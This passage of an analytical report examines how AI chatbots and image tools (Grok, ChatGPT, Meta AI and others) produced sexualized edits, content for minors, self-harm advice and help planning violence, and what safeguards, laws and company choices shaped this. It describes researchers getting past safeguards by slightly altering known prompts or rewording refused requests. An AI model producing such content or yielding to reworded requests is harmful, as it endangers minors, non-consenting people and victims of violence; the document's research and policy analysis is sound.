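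Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the assistants refused some requests to remove dresses, so their filters seem to check for nudity more than for whether the person would object. The portrait depicted nobody real, so the test harmed no one but can't show how the assistants would treat a photograph of an actual woman. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

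#### Circumvention and Sora

Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, announced in June 2026 that it had got ChatGPT to make sexualized and graphically violent images. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4. Mindgard's researchers circumvented its safeguards by making small changes to a prompt that was already widely known. The altered prompt did not directly ask for sex or violence, so a filter that reads only the request would have had little to detect.

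OpenAI investigated and added safeguards against that type of prompt. Mindgard then found other ways around them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). The case shows that a determined expert could still get past ChatGPT's filters in mid-2026, but not how often ordinary users do.

The evidence about Sora, OpenAI's video app, is thinner. Gold writes that researchers found AI-generated videos on Sora and TikTok showing apparent minors in sexualized clothing or positions. OpenAI replied that it "strictly prohibits" using its models to exploit or harm children. CNN's article does not give the number of videos or make clear whether they depicted real children or invented ones. It also does not describe what users had typed, so readers cannot tell whether plain requests were enough to produce the videos.

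### Sexual conversations with minors

Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Reuters revealed in August 2025. It defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

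Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. His statement is hard to reconcile with the document's approval by three departments. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office objected that the company had used the guidelines internally and revised them only when Reuters exposed them.

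Meta's rules don't show how often its chatbots did what the rules permitted, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes Meta's later promise that its chatbots would avoid sexual conversations with minors. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised standards, so outsiders have to judge the change by testing the chatbots.

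In April 2025 TechCrunch journalists created more than half a dozen ChatGPT accounts with birthdates indicating ages from 13 to 17, and opened each conversation with a short sexual request. Within a few messages ChatGPT usually offered sexual stories, although OpenAI's written rules prohibited this (TechCrunch, *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations*, 2025). The journalists had to press for the more explicit material, and ChatGPT often warned that its guidelines ruled out fully explicit content. It refused only once, when a journalist mentioned that the user was under 18, even though every account already had a child's birthdate.

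OpenAI blamed a bug and said it was deploying a fix, but it did not explain the bug. Changes the company had made two months earlier are at least as plausible a cause. It had revised its specifications so that ChatGPT would avoid fewer sensitive topics, and had removed some warning messages. A change meant to reduce needless refusals for adults could easily have led ChatGPT to answer requests from children that it should have refused. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that tests before launch should have caught the behavior.

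In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would train ChatGPT to stop flirting with underage users (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). That restriction seems to have worked. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. The institute, which receives some of its funding from AI companies, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026.

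This protection depends on OpenAI knowing the user's age. Since January 2026, the company has estimated it from signs such as usage patterns and conversation topics, to catch children who register as adults. The institute's testers registered as adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days of testing. *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, by Keegan, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. That error rate became a bigger problem when OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotica. The company postponed the mode in early spring 2026.

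### Self-harm and violence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025. They allege that over months of conversations ChatGPT encouraged him towards suicide, helped him draft a note and urged him not to confide in adults, according to Poliverso's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. If they are right, the failure lay less in any single answer than in how the conversations developed, which tests built on isolated prompts are poorly suited to detect.

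OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. In November 2026 CCDH, which now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published a test of those controls and ChatGPT's other protections. Its researchers set up four accounts with the birthdates of 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. They sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 41% of the answers harmful. They then reworded the prompts that had drawn acceptable answers, and the harmful share rose to 82%, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

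Only the 41% figure describes regular output. If both percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, simple rewording got past roughly seven in ten of the refusals or safe answers. That is a high rate for methods that need no technical skill, and a 13-year-old could plausibly think of some of them.

CCDH defined harm broadly. It counted an answer as harmful if it gave information that could enable the behavior or made the behavior seem normal, even if the answer also included warnings or a crisis line. In one exchange, ChatGPT stated that it could not write menus for extreme calorie limits and then supplied hypothetical examples. Most parents would call that a failure, but other answers may have been less clearly harmful, and a stricter definition would have produced a lower figure.

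The evidence on parental alerts is clearer because an alert either arrives or does not. CCDH linked each of its accounts to a parent's account. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although OpenAI had announced in August that it was adding notifications about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts across more than a dozen new accounts, even when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the system apparently reacts more to accumulated history than to how serious a message is.

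The institute ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the August launch, so its study shows the effect of OpenAI's changes better than CCDH's does. Some protections got worse after the launch, and ChatGPT still failed to direct the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should. In mid-November Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). CCDH says its earlier research is helping the state's case, so it now has a stake in a dispute about the safety it measures.

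#### Ten assistants on planned violence

CCDH worked with CNN on its widest comparison of chatbots. In November and December 2025, CCDH's researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. They tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The ten did not include Grok, and two of them, Character.AI and Replika, are more companion apps than general-purpose assistants.

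Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, the search assistant Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of an attack, doing so in 76% of its responses. Gizmodo considered the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigor. Eighteen scenarios are too few to rank chatbots with similar scores, but they are enough to distinguish Claude from Meta AI.

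Meta's results show that one test cannot establish an assistant's safety in general. Its Llama model refused every sexual edit that Reuters requested in January, but weeks earlier Meta AI had assisted with nearly every planned attack in a violence test. Companies apparently build separate protections for different subjects and put more effort into some than others. After the violence test, Meta told CNN that it had made a fix, without giving details, and Microsoft said that new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. CCDH's researchers doubted that Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic had since rolled back a long-standing safety pledge.

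### Hate speech and false statements about real people

Grok has also produced unlawful non-sexual material. In July 2025, days after Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved it, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI then reversed some of its changes. That November, Grok posted in French a claim that Holocaust deniers have long made about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and French prosecutors added the post to an existing inquiry into X.

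Image generation raised the same problem. AI Forensics reports in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that the Grok-generated images it collected around New Year included Nazi and ISIS material, which it considers illegal. Whether such material is illegal depends on the country, since American law protects a good deal of speech that France and Germany punish.

Meta's written standards, which Reuters obtained, banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people over protected characteristics. They allowed a request for an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Reuters that producing such material differs morally and technically from letting a user post it, though the legal question is not yet settled. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters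 had raised, and the company had no comment on the one about race.

False statements about named people arise differently, because a language model generates likely text, which can include false accusations. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the United States Capitol, and they settled in August 2025.

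Meta's standards relied on warnings too. They allowed the chatbot to write a false article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it labeled the claim as untrue. Such a label may protect a company while the text stays in the chat, but anyone who copies the article can leave the label out, and then it no longer helps the person described.

### Four kinds of cause and the missing rates

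| Case | Main cause | Regular output? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots flirting with minors | Written policy | Yes |
| ChatGPT's erotica for accounts of minors | A bug, according to OpenAI; possibly looser rules | Yes, within a few messages |
| Bikini edits by Gemini and ChatGPT | Weak filter | Yes |
| ChatGPT images obtained by Mindgard | Weak filter | No, circumvention |
| Sora videos of apparent minors | Unknown | Unknown |
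| ChatGPT's answers on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | Weak filter | Yes for 41% of prompts; the rest of the 82% took rewording |
| Help with planned violence from eight chatbots | Weak filter | Yes |
| False accusations against Walters and Starbuck | False statement made by the model | Yes |

The cause of a failure affects what an injured person could prove. A written policy is direct evidence that a company knew what its product might do and accepted it. A bug or a weak filter is only indirect evidence, though journalists found several of these easily. Grok's antisemitic posts are harder to classify, because they followed a change that xAI made on purpose, but the company may not have wanted that result.

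Few companies publish how often their assistants produce forbidden material in real use. The percentages from Reuters and CCDH are shares of prompts that testers chose for being risky, so they do not mean that 41% of teenagers' questions to ChatGPT get harmful answers. Fontana and colleagues could estimate a rate for Grok, about 3% of image conversations on X, only because Grok replies there in public. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI answer mostly in private, so outsiders have no comparable set of conversations to sample.

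The companies do collect such figures. A newspaper revealed OpenAI's 12% error rate for age estimates. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta had contractors use fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Few sexual images from OpenAI's and Google's tools are known, but without rates from real use, this could be because the tools have better filters, because they receive fewer abusive requests or because the conversations are private. The Reuters test supports the first explanation, at least for users who admit that the person in the photograph has not consented.

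## Which safeguards can stop such output, and where do they fall short?

Safeguards range from screening a model's training data to removing pictures after publication. Each uses different information, so each misses different things. All of them are limited because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and because developers are generally not allowed to generate CSAM, even to test their own safeguards.

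### Screening the training data

Developers can leave websites known to host CSAM out of their training data, compare each image with lists of known abuse images, and run classifiers, models trained to sort images into categories. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods and their limits. Several of the researchers work at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse.

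The lists hold hashes, short codes that software computes from an image. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also matches near-identical versions, such as a resized copy. Both require someone to have already found the image and added its hash to the list, so a newly generated picture has no entry. British border officers face the same limit when they scan phones against a police database of millions of known files. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, acknowledges that the scan misses newly made material. Hash matching can therefore clean training data, stop users from uploading known abuse images and catch copies, but it is almost useless for checking new output.

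Even removing all CSAM from the training data would not make a model safe, because the model can learn what children look like from innocent photographs and what nudity looks like from adult pornography, then combine the two. Kale and colleagues call this concept fusion and demonstrated it with harmless features. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. With enough training examples, the models could still generate that combination. So a generated sexual image of a child does not prove that the model's training data contained CSAM.

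To keep a model from combining children with adult sexual content, a developer has to remove one or the other from its training data. Child safety organizations recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images, including keyword searches and age estimates from faces. The best found 94%, which would leave six million pictures of children in a dataset that started with 100 million.

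Creţu and colleagues then trained models on filtered data and tried to generate a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for CSAM. They needed at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability. Even a modest chance per prompt is enough for that. If each prompt succeeds with probability r, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a 20% chance each time, for example, 12 prompts succeed at least once with a probability of 93%.

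Filtering had some effect, as the children that filtered models generated looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. But the filtered models also became worse at generating lawful pictures, such as those of playgrounds and young mothers. Further training on 1,000 pictures of children undid most of the protection, which matters mainly for models that people can download and alter. The number of prompts may not carry over to CSAM, because glasses, which stood in for nudity, cover only a small part of the picture.

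The other option is to remove adult nudity from the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a downloadable image model, left out pictures that scored high for explicit content, but researchers later found that the model could still generate such content. Data screening does even less to protect an adult whose photograph a stranger uploads, because the stranger supplies the face and the model can learn enough about bodies and swimwear from lawful pictures.

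### Rules on editing photographs of real people

A company can ban revealing edits made without the consent of the person pictured, or ban all revealing edits of real people. A consent rule depends on information the software usually lacks, because few users will volunteer, as Reuters' testers did, that the person has not consented. A blanket ban requires the software to determine only whether the picture shows a real person and whether the edit would be revealing.

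In borderline cases, it is hard to judge whether a picture shows a real person and whether it is revealing. An edited photograph usually keeps the person's face, but a picture generated from words alone may resemble someone only partly. Legal guidance does not specify how close the likeness must be, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and MIT. The study adds that people and software do not always agree on whether two faces belong to the same person. When Fontana and colleagues labelled Grok's pictures, they sometimes disagreed about whether the person was real. "Revealing" also needs a definition, because a rule that names only bikinis does not cover leotards.

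A rule also binds only the company that adopts it. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services, 70% of which complied with requests to put a face into a nude image. If one assistant refuses, a determined user may turn to one of those services, though the refusal still makes the abuse harder and less public than it was with Grok on X.

### Filters on the request and the finished image

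A request classifier uses the text and any uploaded photograph to estimate how likely it is that the user is asking for something forbidden. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the company has chosen, the software refuses. Because this happens before the model generates anything, a correct refusal means the model never creates the illegal image.

The classifier can miss harmful requests because a prompt's wording is a poor guide to the output, as Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT showed. It needs realistic examples to recognize disguised requests, and Kale and colleagues warn that prompts invented by testers may not resemble what offenders type. Companies could pool the abusive requests they receive, which would help most with patterns that at least one of them has already noticed.

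A classifier that checks the finished image can catch a harmful picture regardless of what the user typed. But it cannot determine whether an adult in the picture consented, and it cannot settle every legal question. In the United States, for example, a court decides whether an invented image is obscene, based partly on community standards and the work's artistic or scientific value.

Age is the hardest thing to judge from an image. Researchers have studied age estimation mostly on clear faces, but generated pictures may hide the face or show only part of a body. Even a clear face doesn't reliably show whether someone is 17 or 18. A company can block sexual images of anyone who appears to be under, say, 25, which would stop more images of teenagers but also block more images of adults.

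Developers also struggle to train a classifier on CSAM itself, because possessing it is illegal in most circumstances. They can instead combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, but an image gets through if either one misses it. If each catches 95% of the relevant cases and their errors are independent, together they catch only about 90%.

### What a 99% filter lets through

A filter with low error rates still makes many mistakes on a large service. Suppose a service receives a million image requests a day, of which 3% are forbidden. If its filter catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, each day it lets through 300 forbidden requests and blocks 9,700 permitted ones.

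- Of the 30,000 forbidden requests, it blocks 29,700 and lets through 300.
- Of the 970,000 lawful requests, it blocks 9,700.

About a quarter of the blocked requests are therefore lawful, and the service still produces more than 100,000 forbidden images a year. The numbers are invented, but the 3% share of abusive requests is close to what Fontana and colleagues found for Grok on X. They counted only requests that Grok had fulfilled, so the share among all requests was probably higher.

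The company can make the filter stricter. If it then caught 99.9% of forbidden requests but wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, it would let through 30 forbidden images a day and block 48,500 lawful requests. Alternatively, the company can add a second filter as accurate as the original. Ideally, this would reduce the number of forbidden images let through each day from 300 to three, but it would roughly double the number of lawful requests blocked. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because two filters tend to miss the same ambiguous cases.

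To see what a blanket rule changes, suppose that all 30,000 forbidden requests are for revealing edits of real people without their consent, and that another 20,000 requests are for similar edits that the people pictured want. The filter's error rates stay the same.

| Requests per day | Consent required | All revealing edits of real people forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual edits let through | 300 | 300 |
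| Wanted edits blocked | 200 | 19,800 |
| Other lawful requests blocked | 9,500 | 9,500 |

On these figures, the blanket rule blocks about three times as many lawful requests and lets through just as many non-consensual edits. But the left-hand column assumes a filter that can detect consent with 99% accuracy, and no such filter exists. The same photograph and words can come from the woman pictured or from a stranger, so a real filter would have to allow most of the 50,000 edits, including the abusive ones, or block most of them, including the consensual ones.

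The blanket rule depends on something the software can often determine from the picture, rather than on consent. Users therefore gain nothing by lying about consent, and a company or regulator can test the rule with volunteers. However, people lose some lawful uses of their own photographs, such as a swimwear seller's edits of her own catalogue.

### Checks over a whole conversation

Filters that judge one request at a time can miss harm that builds up over several requests. Fontana and colleagues found that users often sexualized a photograph through a series of small edits, each of which might look harmless alone. A request that changes only a pose, for example, is hard to interpret without the earlier picture. The researchers recommend that software examine the original photograph, any reference images, the full exchange and the finished picture together before publication.

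A safeguard that checks a whole conversation would have more information than a filter on one message, but also more chances to misread an innocent sequence of edits. It was proposed without being tested, so its error rates are unknown. The company would have to keep and analyze more of what users write, which would reduce the privacy of their chats. A check limited to one conversation would also have no record of what the same user did in another.

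Testing each editing tool separately can also miss failures. Mai and colleagues cite research in which filling in part of a picture brought back nudity that developers thought they had removed from a model. A company therefore has to test the tools in combination, as customers will use them.

### Account limits, reporting and removal

Account limits restrict users rather than images. Suspending the few users behind most of the confirmed images on X would help, but it would come too late for their first victims, and the suspended users might return under new names. Identity checks would make returning harder, but would require everyone else to give the company more personal data.

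American platforms must report CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they become aware of it. Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that since 2024 platforms have had to preserve the reported material for a year, because investigators were losing evidence under the earlier, shorter period. Reporting depends on detection, so an image that gets past every filter reaches the authorities only if a person notices it.

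The Take It Down Act gives American platforms 48 hours to remove an image after the person pictured makes a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Perceptual hashes can extend that search to altered copies, but they cannot find a new image of the same person, who would have to discover and report it separately.

How well removal works also depends on how seriously a platform treats complaints. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. The audit predates both Grok's image editing and the 48-hour rule, so it is weaker evidence of how X handles such complaints now.

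Labels and watermarks that identify AI-made images help investigators more than they help victims. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says this is mainly because CSAM does harm even if nobody shares it, and its makers have little incentive to disclose that it is artificial. A watermark can still help the police trace an image to the model that produced it.

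Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model itself. Someone who downloads a model can remove its filters and use it unobserved. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from openly available models, so even perfect safeguards on ChatGPT or Grok would leave much of the wider problem in place.

### Why developers cannot freely test for CSAM

In the United States, a tester who asks a model for CSAM to find out whether it can produce it may be committing a crime. Kale and colleagues describe what American law allows different groups to do. Developers can use hashes of known material but generally cannot hold the images or train on them. Hotlines such as the national center can hold the images but may not generate new ones. Only law enforcement may generate CSAM to assess a model, and police forces might lack the money or expertise to do so.

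Some developers avoid such tests altogether. Others use substitutes, such as checking separately whether a model can depict children and adult nudity. The ability to depict both is a warning sign, but the test does not measure how often the model's filters would block the combination. Mai and colleagues caution that a model may represent real abuse material differently from the substitutes, so a safeguard that works in testing could fail in use.

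Outsiders cannot easily check the testing that companies do. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that independent researchers cannot validate developers' internal results and lack the legal protections that conventional security researchers have. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how.

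#### Britain's testing defence

Britain has gone furthest towards solving this. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister create a defence for people whom the government authorizes to test whether a technology can produce forbidden material. The defence can cover making indecent images of children, and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults. The minister can attach conditions to an authorization and withdraw it. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, authorized testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to find and remove CSAM online.

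The government's reason, given in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025), was that without testing, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations. Both houses of Parliament must approve those regulations in draft, under the procedure named in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). In November, Mai and colleagues wrote that the defence was not yet operational, so a British developer could not rely on it.

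#### Proposals in the United States

Mai and colleagues found no comparable testing exemption in American law. Mithani reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws against possessing CSAM. These exemptions are of limited use because they do not protect testers from federal prosecution.

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, has called for a narrow federal safe harbor, a law that would protect companies from prosecution for genuine tests. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. That would reduce the risk but exclude the independent researchers who could check a company's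 claims.

Two recent bills in Congress address neighboring problems:

- **The PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act**, which Senator John Cornyn introduced in July 2025, concerns training data. It would have the federal standards agency NIST write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets. Developers who followed it would receive conditional immunity from civil suits, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).
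- **The Safe Cloud Storage Act**, which passed its first chamber in May 2026, would protect approved companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

Neither summary describes any permission to generate CSAM in order to test a model.

The legal obstacle accounts for only some of what went wrong with Grok. A developer can test revealing edits of adults with photographs of volunteers, much as CBS News did with one of its reporters. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI was much interested in making its model safer.

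## Were Grok's outputs a design choice?

Many of xAI's critics call Grok's sexualized images a design choice, which the company denies. The phrase can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

| Meaning | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|
| Intended feature | xAI wanted Grok to make images of this kind |
| Foreseeable result | xAI released the tool without adequate safeguards, when it knew or should have known how people would use it |
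| Toleration after notice | xAI found out about the images and let them continue, although it could have stopped them |
| Failure despite reasonable safeguards | xAI took the precautions of a careful developer, and some images got through anyway |

The answer also depends on the kind of image. xAI advertised nudity of invented adults, so that was plainly intended. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted sexual images of children. The hardest cases to judge are revealing edits of real adults, which were central to the surge.

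### Spicy mode and xAI's intentions

When xAI launched Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025, "Spicy" was one of four options for turning a generated picture into a video. An xAI employee posted that the mode "can do nudity", according to Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups to federal and state authorities. EPIC (2025), a privacy group in the coalition, explained that users saw the option once they had switched on adult content in Grok's settings. Musk promoted "Spicy" that month by suggesting that this kind of content had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed.

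xAI also changed how it trained Grok. A Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company had at first advised reviewers to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

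None of this shows that xAI wanted nude pictures of real people. When the coalition tested Grok Imagine on 11 August, xAI did not offer the spicy option for uploaded photographs. It would have had little reason to exclude them if it wanted nude fakes of real people. However, users could easily get round the limit by generating a lookalike and then animating it. A journalist at The Verge obtained topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, without asking for nudity.

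Accounts of the state lawsuits differ on whether that limit lasted. According to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), the states allege that spicy mode works on existing photographs of people. Silverman says Oregon's complaint concerns AI-generated images that users turned into video. If xAI did extend the mode to uploaded photographs, that decision would be strong evidence of intent.

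Musk said in January that Grok's rule was to allow upper-body nudity for imaginary adults but not for real ones, which he called the standard of R-rated films. This is also evidence against an intention to undress real people. But the rule covers only nudity. Musk also said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state, and in many places the law did not clearly forbid a bikini edit. In those places, Grok could put a stranger in a bikini without her consent under both rules.

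Musk's own posts suggest that he regarded such edits as a normal use of the product. On 31 December he replied "Perfect" to Grok's picture of him in a bikini. The City of Baltimore argues that this amounted to marketing, because he is the owner and public face of both companies. Musk could consent to a picture of himself, so that post alone is weak evidence of how he viewed edits of other people. But Gold reports that he also reposted a picture of Bill Gates in a bikini, which makes it hard for xAI to present revealing edits of real people as a malfunction.

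xAI could also have had a lawful use in mind. Copyleaks found that the trend may have begun with adult-content creators who asked Grok to sexualize their own photographs for advertising. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had not agreed.

#### The published instructions about children

xAI publishes some of the instructions it gives Grok, and Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined them in January. A rule that xAI labeled "the highest priority" forbids Grok to help with requests that "clearly intend to engage" in creating or sharing CSAM. The same instructions tell Grok to "assume good intent" when users ask for images of young women, and explain that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage. Virginia cites the more permissive passages in its complaint.

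These instructions strongly suggest how xAI chose to handle doubt about age, but they do little to show that it wanted CSAM. The advice is literally true, since a teenager can be 18 or 19, and it may prevent needless refusals of text questions. It is much riskier when a user asks Grok to sexualize a picture, because a wrong guess about age can produce an illegal image. xAI had last updated the public copy about two months earlier, so it apparently did not revise these rules when it added the image editor to X in December.

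Virginia's complaint, as quoted by Harrison Dupré, alleges that Musk's companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms with CSAM". Nobody disputes that they intended the release, but that doesn't establish that they intended or expected the result. The evidence that they could have expected it is considerably stronger than the evidence that they intended it.

### What xAI could have foreseen

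xAI's own staff had seen requests to undress people for months before the surge. The person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that such requests came up often from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one worker's impression, not a measured rate. In June, a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

Outside groups then predicted the harm in writing. The August coalition noted that xAI could lift its limit on real photographs at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". RAINN, the largest American organization against sexual violence, gave the same warning in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

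Similar warnings reportedly came from inside X. Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A source at X told CNN that staff had also raised concerns with Musk himself about inappropriate content. If these accounts are right, employees had already told managers about the problem, so managers did not have to foresee it themselves. But most of the sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the messages.

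xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. This is the most quoted figure about xAI's safety work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and sexual images may not have been its responsibility.

The reported gaps in responsibility for Grok's images are more telling. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact and had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. At xAI, a few senior leaders oversaw product safety and model behavior. Three of them, including Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, announced their departures around the time the editor reached X. CNN's source said that shortly before the surge, Musk had told staff he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. The source did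 not say which restrictions, so Musk may have been complaining about limits on fiction.

The decision to place the editor inside X is better documented than any of this. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) describes the edit button that X put on top of the images people posted. Adding the button required deliberate engineering. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that merging the tools into X let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. The Consumer Federation of America wrote in January that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company".

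Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built". Removing a safeguard requires a decision, but one may go unbuilt through neglect. The limit on uploaded photographs belonged to spicy mode, and the editor on X was a different feature, so xAI may have launched the editor without an equivalent limit and never decided to lift the existing one. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the European Commission had assessed Grok, which is at least as consistent with neglect as with a deliberate choice.

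#### Were better safeguards available?

A developer is easier to blame for a foreseeable harm that it had a practical way to prevent. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can scan an image for a child and make the system more cautious if it finds one. He added that such checks slow the product down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Other developers accepted those drawbacks, at least for the plainest requests. The changes xAI later made to Grok in Minnesota are further evidence of what was feasible.

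Some safeguards would not have required software to interpret the picture. In January a large group of state attorneys general asked xAI to let every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia. X already knows which account posted a photograph, so it could also have let only that account request edits. A stranger could still have saved the picture and uploaded it again, but could not have had it edited just by replying to the post. That such a simple safeguard was available undercuts the argument that the problem was technically too hard.

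### What xAI did once it knew

xAI knew about the images by 1 January at the latest. That day a user complained on X that promoting bikini pictures without protecting children was "wildly irresponsible", and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. This is better evidence than the post about "lapses in safeguards" from Grok's account, which Baltimore's lawyers treat as an admission by the companies, since Grok posts in response to users. Even its separate apology for sexualizing two girls came at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out.

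On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The image tools stayed free on X for about another six days, and X did not announce its ban on revealing edits until 14 January. That is a short time to design and test a new filter, but a long time to leave on a feature that is producing hundreds of thousands of images a day.

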